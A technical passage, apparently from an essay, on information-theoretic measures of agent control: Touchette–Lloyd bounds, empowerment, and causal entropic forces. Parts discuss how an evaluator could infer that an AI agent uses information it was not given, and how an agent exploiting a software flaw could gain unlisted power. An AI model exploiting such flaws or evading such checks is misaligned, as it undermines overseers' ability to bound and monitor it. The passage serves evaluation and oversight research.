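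Counting an agent's tools is therefore a poor way to estimate its control. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may get more distinct responses from a few tools it combines flexibly than from many it uses rigidly. An agent with a very large set of options also has to use some of its capacity just to choose among them.

Ashby's law leaves out much of what an evaluator would want to know. Like entropy, it doesn't depend on which outcomes the agent prefers. It also counts all disturbances equally, however severe they are, so a power station that can handle 999 kinds of minor fault but explodes when one other kind occurs has nearly all the variety it needs. The count depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. And an agent may have the right response available for every disturbance but still choose the wrong one.

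### Must a good controller contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby addressed the problem of choosing the right response with the *good regulator theorem*. Chin and colleagues quote its best-known form, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They take it to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of its surroundings, including the later effects of its actions.

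Conant and Ashby proved something narrower. Among regulators that respond to the state of a system and minimize the entropy of the outcome, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is therefore a function of the state, and this function is all that "model" means in the theorem.

In the dial example, the function is "from position x, turn by 8 − x". An eight-line lookup table can implement it without representing anything else about dials. If the dial is welded in place, the simplest optimal regulator does the same thing in every state, and even that constant response counts as a model. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that are good but not optimal.

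### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd proved a bound that holds for every controller. It compares two kinds of policy. A *blind policy* chooses actions without regard to the state of the environment, while a *sighted policy* can base them on that state. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. Earplugs are blind because they dampen whatever sound arrives. Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it.

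Let X now be the state before the agent acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Then, for every policy,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

An agent can therefore exceed the best blind reduction by at most one bit for each bit of information that its actions carry about the state. The proof that Touchette and Lloyd gave in 2004 is short:

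1. Pick one action a, and look only at the occasions when the sighted agent takes it. The starting states on those occasions have the distribution P(X|a). A blind agent that always took action a from that distribution would get exactly the same outcomes. So the entropy reduction on those occasions is at most B.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
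4. Therefore H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

Ashby's law is the special case in which no fixed action can reduce entropy, so B = 0. When B is positive, it has the same role as the buffering constant K.

The dial is one of these special cases. A fixed turn moves every position by the same amount, so it leaves the entropy unchanged whatever the starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd prove that no random mixture of blind actions beats the best single one, so choosing turns at random doesn't help either. B is therefore zero, and an agent needs at least one bit of information about the starting position for each bit of entropy it removes.

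| What the agent sees | Information used | Lowest possible entropy of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 bits |
| Whether the start is odd or even | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The remainder after dividing the start by 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The exact start | 3 bits | 0 |

An agent can also waste information. Suppose it sees the exact start x but turns the dial the wrong way, by x steps instead of 8 − x. The dial always ends on an even number, with all four equally likely. The agent used 3 bits of information but removed only 1 bit of entropy. Anyone who sees where the dial stops learns 2 bits about which turn the agent made, and these account for the difference. On the dial, the entropy removed always equals I(X;A) − I(Y;A), so an agent wastes no information only if the final position is independent of its turn.

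Touchette and Lloyd give a continuous example of the same waste. A controller tries to bring a quantity to zero using a sensor whose noise is as strong as the signal, so the sensor provides half a bit of information. Subtracting the full reading leaves the quantity as uncertain as before, while subtracting half the reading reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, which uses all the information the sensor provides.

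They also consider a sensor that reports which of two positions a dial is in and is sometimes wrong. If both positions are equally likely and the sensor is right nine times in ten, it provides about 0.53 bits, and a controller that follows it removes exactly that much entropy. A sensor that is always wrong provides a full bit. A controller that follows it removes all the uncertainty by putting the dial in the wrong position every time. This is perfect control when measured by entropy reduction, although attainment is zero.

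In some systems, B is negative. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. Their controller tried to hold it near an unstable point, where nearby values move apart at every step. Uncertainty therefore grows under any blind action, and the controller needs information just to stop that growth. At the most unstable of their four target points, the spread of values grows by a factor of about 1.73 per step, so the controller needs at least log₂ 1.73 = 0.79 bits per step. In about 10,000 simulated runs per setting, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings to a grid came close to the bound, while one with a randomly noisy sensor fell clearly short of it.

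The basic theorem covers one action by a controller without memory. An agent that acts repeatedly learns from its earlier actions, so Touchette and Lloyd's extension to continuous control conditions every quantity on the controller's history. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar results for physical entropy under repeated feedback.

### The five-bit guessing game

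The bound can be far from the true figure. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the agent enters a string of its own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The agent wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

The game starts with 5 bits of entropy. A blind agent does best by entering the same string every time, say 11111. When the computer picks 11111, the output becomes 00000, so 00000 appears twice as often as before and 11111 never appears. This leaves 4.94 bits. An agent that sees the whole string can copy it and leave no entropy. An agent that sees only the first few bits can copy those and guess 1 for the rest.

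*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, calculates B for this game. The best case for a blind agent is a computer that picks 00000 or 11111 with equal probability. Always entering 11111 then reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, so B = 1. An observer who sees only the outputs can infer that the agent used at least 5 − H(Y) − 1 bits of information, if that number is positive.

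| Bits seen | Entropy left | Information an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | none |
| 1 | 4.85 bits | none |
| 2 | 4.64 bits | none |
| 3 | 4.11 bits | none |
| 4 | 2.83 bits | at least 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 0 | at least 4 bits |

An agent that sees three of the five bits reduces entropy by no more than the bound allows for a blind agent. Seeing the last bit lets the agent remove another 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction but not the reduction from each additional bit.

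An observer who can change the conditions can infer more. *Proof Explained* tests the agent that sees four bits on strings that all end in 1. Its guess is then always right, so it reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, and the observer can infer that it sees at least 3 bits. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. B is then zero, and the same test shows that the agent sees all 4 bits.

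### When one observed bit unlocks many

Whether seeing one more bit lets an agent perform at most one more bit of optimization depends on how we count bits of optimization. Suppose we give the agent a random message to write into the world, and score the agent by how many bits of the message an onlooker can recover from the outcome. This is a version of channel capacity in which the agent can see part of the environment before it acts.

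Suppose the agent must now submit a guess at a random 50-bit password along with a message of a million bits. The message becomes the outcome if the guess is right, and otherwise the outcome is all zeros. An agent that doesn't know the password has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has seen the password can write about a million bits, so observing 50 bits allows about a million bits of optimization.

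A one-bit password has a similar effect. If the final bit of the agent's message must match a hidden coin toss, an agent that can't see the coin succeeds about half the time. Seeing the coin roughly doubles the score, which adds about half a million bits for a million-bit message. An agent can always guess what it can't see, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that one observed bit can't do much more than double the score. Doubling can't be the whole rule, because on a dial with two positions, one observed bit raises the score from zero to one.

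The Touchette–Lloyd theorem holds in the password case because of how it defines B. In an entropy version of the case, entering the right password sets a million random bits to zero. The agent sees 50 bits and removes a million. But B covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. With that distribution, a blind agent that enters the fixed password also removes a million bits. So B is a million, and the theorem allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits. This bound is correct but doesn't help an observer, who could watch a million bits of entropy disappear and still be unable to infer that the agent had seen anything.

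Calculating B only for the starting distribution the agent actually faced does not fix this, because the resulting inequality is false. In the harsher guessing game, suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, and neither is 00000. An agent that sees the choice uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind agent that always guesses one of the two is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.48. The inequality would limit the sighted agent's entropy reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but that agent achieves +1.

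The extra power in the password case comes from the lock and what it protects. Banks, safes and computer networks all work this way, so we can't usefully limit our estimate of what an AI agent can do by measuring how much information it has read.

### From low entropy to a chosen goal

Entropy reduction is an odd goal, because hardly anyone wants an outcome just because it is predictable. Wentworth's equivalence suggests also looking at how closely the outcome matches a particular model. A 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does this by replacing low entropy with a goal distribution G, which gives the probability that each outcome should have.

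The extension measures an agent's failure as the KL divergence from G to the distribution of outcomes that the agent produces, averaged over the starting states. An agent that matches G in every state has a failure of zero. Let F be the lowest failure that any blind agent can achieve from the same starting distribution. If a sighted agent matches G exactly, then

I(X;A) ≥ F.

For an imperfect agent, a similar inequality holds with a correction term.

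We can explain the exact case by comparing the sighted agent with a blind agent that takes each action just as often but doesn't look at the state. The agents affect outcomes only through their actions, so their outcomes can't differ more, in KL divergence, than their choices of action do. The average divergence between their choices is I(X;A). The best blind agent does at least as well as the one described here.

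Suppose it rains half the time, and a person has to go outside with an umbrella if it's raining and without one if it's dry. The person can also stay at home, which counts as failure. The best blind policy is to go out and take the umbrella half the time at random. This succeeds half the time in either weather, so F = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person who always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, which is exactly what looking out of the window gives.

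The person who always succeeds turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather into a certain outcome. Someone who always stays at home does the same without looking at anything, because their outcome is always failure. B is therefore at least 1 bit, so an observer can't use the original theorem to infer that the successful person looked out of the window. With the extension, the observer can infer this even about someone who succeeds only 99% of the time.

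The extension also gives the right answer in the password example. If the goal is to wipe the store, the best blind policy is to guess every password with equal probability. It succeeds one time in 2⁵⁰, so F is 50 bits. An agent that always succeeds must have at least 50 bits of information, which is the length of the password. For the dial with the goal Y = 0, the same calculation gives 3 bits.

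The goal G can also have high entropy. A strong poker player deliberately mixes raises, calls and folds because opponents can exploit a predictable player, so low entropy would be a sign of bad play. In this case, G can be the mixture that game theory recommends.

F is also easier to calculate than B. An iterative calculation that starts with all actions equally likely converges on the best blind policy, as long as each outcome the goal calls for can result from at least one action. Finding B requires searching over every possible starting distribution.

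### What an optimal policy reveals about its world

All these results concern information about the current state of the world. An agent also needs to know how the world works. In the dial example, it has to know both that the dial is at 5 and that a turn of 3 steps moves it from 5 to 0.

Another result puts a number on this second kind of knowledge. Take a world with n states and m actions, where each action in each state leads to the next state with some fixed probabilities. An observer knows none of these probabilities and considers all possible sets of them equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is best for earning some reward that depends on the state. This tells the observer

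n log₂ m bits

about how the world works. In almost every such world, exactly one deterministic policy is optimal. There are mⁿ possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. For a world with eight states and eight actions, like the dial, this is 8 × 3 = 24 bits.

The 24-bit figure is the same for every reward that isn't constant across states, so it can't be used to distinguish an ambitious goal from a trivial one. It holds whether the agent aims for total reward over a fixed period, long-run average reward, or reward that counts for less the later it comes. For a fixed period, the proof also needs a condition on the length of the period or on the starting states.

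The 24 bits measure what an observer learns from the fact that the policy is optimal, not what is inside the agent. A lookup table could carry out the same policy, and whoever wrote the table may have done all the learning. If the agent also succeeds at a very wide range of other goals, an observer can use its choices to estimate the individual transition probabilities.

### Inferring information from control

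An evaluator could use these bounds to detect whether an AI system is using information it isn't supposed to have, without reading the system's reasoning or knowing how it works. Suppose a test environment contains 16 locked accounts, and the evaluator randomly picks the one that will open. The agent gets one attempt per trial. If it opens the right account on every trial, the extended bound implies that its actions carry at least log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the evaluator's choice.

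The bound doesn't show how the agent got the information. The agent may have observed it, been told it, or predicted the random number generator's output. A finite number of trials also gives only an estimate of the agent's success rate. A poor result doesn't show that the agent lacked information, since it may have used it badly or deliberately not used it.

The 4 bits don't measure the agent's power either. Choosing the right account out of 16 takes 4 bits whether the account holds a lunch menu or the payroll of a large company.

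## How many futures could the agent choose among?

An agent that could open any one of 16 accounts has 16 futures to choose from, even if it never opens an account. *Empowerment*, the measure of potential influence that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the channel capacity from an agent's next n actions to its own sensors:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s).

Here s is the present state, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and Sₙ is the sensor reading afterwards or, in some later versions, the state of the world itself. The action frequencies that give the maximum are only part of the calculation, and the agent may never act with those frequencies.

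In a deterministic world, empowerment can be calculated by counting the states the agent can reach. Mutual information equals H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ|A), and the second term is zero because the actions determine the resulting state. The first term is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, so an agent that can reach N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv apply this measure to an agent that can step in four directions or stay put on an endless grid. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but they lead to only 61 cells. The agent's empowerment is therefore log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits, compared with the 11.6 bits it would have if every sequence led to a different cell.

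Noise lowers the figure because the same action can have several results, which may overlap with those of other actions. Suppose a faulty dial stops at a random position half the time, whatever the agent does. Each turn then leads to its intended position with probability 9/16 and to each of the others with probability 1/16. The final position has 3 bits of entropy overall and 2.22 bits once the turn is known, which leaves 0.78 bits.

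| What holds for the dial | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Start known | 3 bits |
| Only the remainder after dividing the start by 4 known | 2 bits |
| Only odd or even known | 1 bit |
| Start unknown and averaged over | 0 |
| Start known, turn ignored half the time | 0.78 bits |
| The same fault, with a light that shows when it happens | 1.5 bits |

The first four rows follow a general ordering from *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). Partial knowledge of the state gives a figure at least as high as averaging over an unknown state, and full knowledge gives a figure at least as high as partial knowledge.

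The last two rows show that empowerment also depends on how well one can infer the agent's action from the result. The light gives the agent no more control of the dial, but it nearly doubles the score because a random result can no longer be mistaken for a deliberate one.

Channel capacity is also a long-run rate. It describes how much information could get through over many uses, with coding to correct the errors. An agent that turns the faulty dial only once can't correct errors this way, and it has a nine in sixteen chance of getting the position it wants.

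### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With noise, using every action equally often may not be best. The standard way to find the best distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability. Other starting values also work, but none may be zero, because the algorithm can't raise a probability from zero.
2. Calculate the overall distribution of results, q, that these probabilities produce.
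3. For each action sequence a, calculate d(a), the KL divergence of its own distribution of results from q. A high d(a) means that the sequence has distinctive results.
4. Average d(a) over the current probabilities. This is the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

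Suppose the dial starts at 0 and the agent can leave it there, turn it to 4, or let a coin toss decide between the two. At first, each option has probability 1/3. The results 0 and 4 are then equally likely overall, so the two definite options have d = 1 bit and the coin toss has d = 0. The first estimate is 2/3 of a bit. Step 5 doubles the weight of each definite option, which lowers the probability of the coin toss to 1/5 and raises the estimate to 0.8 bits. The next two estimates are 0.89 and 0.94 bits, and later ones approach 1 bit as the probability of the coin toss falls toward 0.

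The algorithm is exact in the limit, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, reaching nearly ten million for ten moves on the grid. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends them from the states where they end.

### Continuous systems

Noiseless control over a continuous quantity has infinite capacity, since a real number can have unlimited digits. The simplest remedy is to sort the values into bins, but this can make equivalent states look different. Suppose an agent on a line can move up to 0.2 in either direction, and we round its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach two bins, while from 1.0 it can reach only one. It appears more empowered at 1.5, even though the line is the same everywhere.

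The usual alternative is the *linear-Gaussian method*. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set out the version for a single agent, which works roughly as follows:

1. Predict the path the system would follow if the agent applied no control.
2. Calculate how far a small change in each action would shift the final state, and treat this relationship as a straight line.
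3. Add Gaussian noise to the final state and limit the average power of the actions. Without both, capacity would be infinite.
4. Split the relationship between actions and final state into independent channels, and divide the power among them to get the largest total capacity.

If channel i receives power Pᵢ and has gain gᵢ, meaning the strength of its effect relative to the noise, the total is

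E = Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ).

*Water-filling* gives the best division of power among the channels. All the power goes to the channel with the highest gain until additional power would bring an equal return in the next best channel. The two channels then split any remaining power equally. In a state with gains of 4 and 1, if there are 0.75 units of power, the first channel gets all of it and empowerment is 1 bit. With 2.75 units, the channels get 1.75 and 1, and empowerment is 2 bits.

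In a second state, both gains are 2.5. This state scores 0.95 bits with the smaller amount of power and 2.15 with the larger, so the ranking of the two states reverses as power increases. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum. A controller that always moved towards higher empowerment typically swung the pendulum up and balanced it. With a more powerful motor, the controller could leave the pendulum hanging, because the motor was strong enough to drive it from there to all the necessary states.

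The straight-line approximation is accurate only for small actions, and it blurs sudden changes, such as the moment when an agent gets close enough to an object to push it. The calculation also tests small random actions around a path with no control, whereas the agent may be doing something quite different. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates empowerment around the actions the agent is planning. In the paper's simulations, a hopping robot got up after a fall without being told to and settled into a crouch, which turned out to be more controllable than standing straight.

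### Horizon, distinct states and the chance to react

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because two routes to the same cell can now leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent moves the box just as much. If the box won't move, it blocks some routes and empowerment falls slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits.

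The horizon determines which features of a place affect the score. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the adjacent walls. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. This link can't hold everywhere, since features just beyond the horizon could greatly change a cell's average distance without affecting its empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) examines when empowerment picks out such central states, using a connection with methods that teach agents a range of skills.

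The scores can become uninformative if the horizon is too long. With enough steps, the agent can get from any cell in the maze to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. The scores also become equal if the sensors record every action the agent has taken, because every sequence then counts as a different result. An evaluator would cause the same problem by logging an AI agent's own commands as part of the outcome.

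In the original, open-loop definition, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, it can react to what it observes between actions. Suppose the agent turns the dial, a gust of wind spins it at random, and the agent turns it again. If only the final position counts, an agent that fixed both turns in advance has zero empowerment. An agent that can look at the dial after the gust can set it to any position, so it has 3 bits. The closed-loop version therefore treats the agent's choice of policy, rather than its choice of actions, as the input to the channel. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) describes this substitution.

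Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop measure that adds up, over all steps, how much can be learned about the next state from the actions so far. With T steps and m possible actions, it can't exceed T log₂ m bits, or 6 bits for two turns of the dial. The measure counts the whole path, including where the gust left the dial, so anyone with the record can work out which second turn the agent made. That turn therefore scores 3 bits even if the agent made it blind and couldn't choose where the dial ended up.

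Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that reacting to events would make little difference in most scenarios. That may be true of mazes, where nothing unexpected happens, but it seems much less likely to be true of an AI agent that reads error messages and tries again.

### What the environment permits and what the agent can do

The blind agent's 3 bits show that the same number can describe quite different abilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three kinds of empowerment. *Objective empowerment* uses the true effects of the actions, so it measures what the environment permits. *Subjective empowerment* uses the effects the agent expects. *True empowerment* would measure what the agent can actually do, but the researchers say they have no operational definition of it.

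Suppose an agent turns the dial in the dark. A researcher who knows that the dial starts at 5 calculates an objective empowerment of 3 bits, because the eight turns lead to eight different places. The agent's subjective empowerment is zero, because it considers every result equally likely whatever it does. It can produce any of the eight results but can't choose which one. By contrast, an agent that doesn't know the dial has jammed has 3 bits of subjective empowerment and zero objective empowerment.

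Learning about the environment can bring the two closer. Wilson and colleagues test this in a small maze with cheese on one side, chosen at random, and an electric shock on the other. The simulated agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it goes left or right, it stays there.

- At the start, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. The cue is the other, and empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
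- After going left or right, the agent can't change what it gets, and empowerment is 0.
- After visiting the cue, it can expect a different result from each of the three actions, and empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

These figures depend on a deliberately short list of observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so left and right look different and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

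Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential from actual empowerment. A footballer with the ball could send it in many directions, but one who stands in front of an open goal and wants to score has only one real option. Actual empowerment counts only the actions that an agent's preferences would lead it to choose, so it is zero for an agent that always goes for the cheese and for the agent that always returns the dial to 0.

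Resources can limit an agent too. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) counts only the action sequences that the agent has enough resources at the start to complete. If each step of the dial uses one unit and the agent starts with three, it can turn the dial by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, which is four options, or 2 bits. This is closer to what the agent can do, but it still counts actions that the agent would never think of.

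### Several agents in one world

When several agents share a world, each one's empowerment depends on how the others behave. Suppose a second agent also turns the dial, by B steps. The first agent has 3 bits of empowerment if the second stays still, but none if B is completely random and the first agent can't see it. When the two act independently, their empowerment can't add up to more than 3 bits, the most the dial can hold.

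They can still waste some of it. If the second agent adds 0 or 4 with equal probability and the first uses all eight turns equally often, the first gets 2 bits and the second gets none. If the first instead uses only turns of 0 to 3 steps, equally often, it still gets 2 bits, but the second gets 1. The first agent can therefore remove the second's influence without gaining any itself.

Shah and colleagues extend the linear-Gaussian method to this situation by treating the effects of other agents' actions as noise. Each agent in turn divides its power by water-filling, given the others' current allocations, and the process repeats until no agent would change its own allocation.

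They test this on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with its own motor. When each agent maximizes its own empowerment and one is much stronger, the stronger one tends to stand upright and hold the other back. Agents of similar strength can both get upright, but each is then usually less empowered than a dominant agent. If one agent instead maximizes the other's empowerment, the other can get upright even with a motor too weak to do it alone.

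In a simulated flock of 100 agents, all but one tried to empower a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom to choose a direction.

The unpredictability of other agents matters as well as their strength. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behaviour is hard to predict, so agents that maximize empowerment learn to avoid each other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a person working beside a robot. They calculate the person's empowerment after averaging over the robot's possible actions, so a change in the robot's policy can lower the person's score even if the person's abilities haven't changed.

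### Empowerment per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) divides the information that passes from actions to later observations by the energy the actions are expected to use. *Empowerment per joule* is the highest ratio that any distribution of actions can achieve.

The ratio depends heavily on which energy use we count. Suppose each step of the dial takes one joule and doing nothing takes none. An agent that uses all eight turns equally often gets 3 bits for an average of 3.5 joules, or 0.86 bits per joule. An agent that turns the dial one step 1% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, gets only 0.08 bits but uses an average of 0.01 joules, so it scores about 8 bits per joule. Making the turns rarer raises the ratio without limit. If we add one joule per trial for keeping the machine on, the first agent scores higher, with 0.67 bits per joule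 compared to 0.08.

Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting a curve of the maximum empowerment at each energy budget, along with the idle energy and whether the energy total includes computing and sensing. The ceiling suggested by physics is roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, far beyond what any existing hardware achieves.

The measure suits robots, which have to push things. It is less informative about an AI agent that works through software, because sending a command takes about the same energy whether the command renames a file or shuts down a factory.

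### Does the number describe the agent or its position?

Empowerment mostly describes the agent's situation. Klyubin and colleagues call it a property of the agent's "perception-action loop", which includes the environment. Takahashi and Hayashi say that it isn't meant to score a particular controller, and that any actual policy may achieve less.

A simple script with administrator access to 20 independent on/off settings can produce 2²⁰ different configurations, so it has 20 bits of empowerment. A far more capable AI system that can only answer yes or no has 1 bit. If we replace the script with an expert administrator, or with a program that chooses the settings at random, the objective score is still 20 bits. The score also depends on the situation in the cheese maze, where the same agent scores 1, 0 or 1.585 bits depending on where it stands. The scores therefore seem better suited to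 sorting situations than to sorting agents into low, intermediate and high agency, which is how Wilson and colleagues use them.

Csaky splits each connection between an agent and the world into what the agent controls (its queries, prompts and choice of tool) and what the environment controls (authorization, rate limits and physical contact). Csaky also proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while learning nothing about the hidden state of its world.

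Skill affects the score only if the model of the environment includes it. Tsiokos simulates learning as a change in how actions affect the world, and median empowerment rises from 0.73 to 1.34 bits as skill increases. A researcher who models a surgeon's actions as individual hand movements would give the surgeon and a novice the same score, but listing "remove the appendix" as an action would give the surgeon a higher score.

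The model also has to identify the agent's actions correctly. In another of Tsiokos's tests, a fixed external schedule drives the changes in the world. If the model treats the schedule as the agent's choice, the agent appears to have 1 bit of empowerment, when it really has none.

Objective empowerment depends on the agent's position, which can be useful to an evaluator. It is an upper limit on how much information any agent in that position could pass to the listed outcomes, so an evaluator could calculate it before deciding which permissions to grant, and the limit would still hold after a more capable model took over. But the calculation covers only the listed actions. An AI agent that finds a flaw in the software has an action that nobody listed, and its real empowerment may be much higher than the calculated limit.

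## Does keeping many future paths open measure intelligence or control?

Empowerment counts the futures that an agent could select through its actions. *Causal Entropic Forces*, by Wissner-Gross and Freer, counts every future that could follow from the present state, including those that depend on chance rather than the agent's actions. The paper suggests that a system behaves intelligently when it moves towards states with more possible futures. Press reports presented this as a theory of control, although the formula doesn't distinguish what the agent controls from what happens to it. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* traced intelligence to an impulse to "seize control of future events", and Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* described an agent's effort to secure its future freedom of action.

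### From path entropy to a force

The *causal path entropy* of a state x₀ over a time horizon τ is

S(x₀, τ) = −k_B Σ P(path | x₀) ln P(path | x₀).

The sum, which becomes an integral for continuous motion, covers all paths of duration τ that start at x₀. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, only sets the physical units. Without it, and with base-2 logarithms, the formula gives the entropy of the future paths in bits.

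The *causal entropic force* pushes the system in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest:

F = T_c ∇S(x₀, τ).

The constant T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the push, and τ sets how far into the future the paths extend. Ordinary entropic forces work similarly. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer use future paths in place of present arrangements.

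In the simulations, paths differ because a heat bath keeps giving the moving parts random kicks. To find the force, one averages the first kicks of all possible paths, weighting each kick by −P ln P, where P is the probability of its path. Kicks that lead to a greater diversity of paths therefore get more weight.

The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one future. It also disappears if the laws of motion are the same everywhere, since no place then has more futures than another. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore confine the system to a bounded region and give probability zero to any path that leaves it.

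### Four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushes a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. In the second, a pole hangs from a cart, and the force acts only on the cart. The cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright, from where it can reach any other angle with little energy.

The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence:

- **Tool use.** A large disc stands for the animal. An object sits in a tube too narrow for the large disc, and a smaller disc lies outside. The force drives the large disc into the smaller one, which enters the tube and knocks the object free.
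- **Cooperation.** Two discs in separate compartments each have a handle on the same string. Pulling both handles at once is much more effective at bringing an object within reach. The discs start at uneven positions, and a separate force acts on each. They line up, push down together and retrieve the object.

These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the pole, the energy of the force had to exceed the energy needed to lift it, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

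Wissner-Gross and Freer believe this was the first time a simple physical process had passed such animal tests. However, calculating the force requires the probability of every future path, and therefore a working model of the tube, the string and the discs, which the simulated animals don't have to learn. The formula also counts the movements of every object, including those the force doesn't act on. An object adds much more to the path entropy once it is freed from a tube, so maximizing path entropy already favours solving the puzzle.

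The mathematics was also not entirely new. Canessa (2013) points out in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that the main relations between force and entropy had already appeared in Canessa's 2004 paper, for a simpler model in which particles that don't interact form an elastic body.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force in these simulations should be zero. Suppose time passes in discrete steps, and each new state is the old state plus a predictable change plus random noise. Path entropy is then a sum over the steps:

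S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + E[s₁(x₁)] + … + E[s_{T−1}(x_{T−1})].

sₜ(x) is the uncertainty about the next state for a system in state x at time t, and E averages over the states the system might be in at that time. The predictable change adds no uncertainty, so sₜ(x) is the entropy of the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every state, each term is a constant, so path entropy is the same from every starting state and its gradient is zero. This holds however short the steps are. Kappen notes that the 2013 simulations all use noise of this kind.

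Suppose that every second a gust either moves the dial one step forward or leaves it alone, with equal probability. Over five seconds the dial can follow 32 equally likely paths, which gives 5 bits of path entropy. The entropy is the same from every starting position because the same sequences of gusts can occur anywhere, and each sequence produces a different path.

Whether walls produce a push towards the centre depends on how the calculation treats them. Suppose a particle on a row of five cells takes two steps, each left or right at random. If it bounces back into the end cell whenever it hits a wall, it has four equally likely paths from every cell, or 2 bits, so there is no push. If we instead discard every path that leaves the row and count the rest as equally likely, there is a push towards the centre, because the middle cell keeps four paths (2 bits), its neighbours three (1.58 bits)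 and the end cells two (1 bit).

Kappen accepts that absorbing walls could produce a force, but points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe all their collisions as elastic, meaning that the particle bounces off the walls. Yet their derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. If that cut-off shaped the calculated force, the particle moved to the centre because of how the calculation handled the walls.

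Treating time as continuous doesn't settle the matter, because path entropy diverges as the steps get shorter, so one has to measure it relative to some reference motion. The relative version can vary from state to state and might produce the reported force, but the 2013 paper doesn't specify a reference. Kappen's sum also fails if the paths leave out some of the system's variables. Kappen says this might explain the two animal puzzles, but not the box or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't appear to have published a reply.

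*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with a variant in which the agent gives the system one kick at the start. The variant measures the most information that the kick could carry about the path that follows. This depends on how much the system amplifies a small kick, which differs between an upright pole and a hanging one. The variant supports the intuition behind the 2013 paper, but it is a form of empowerment and replaces the quantity that paper defined.

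### A dial that ignores the agent

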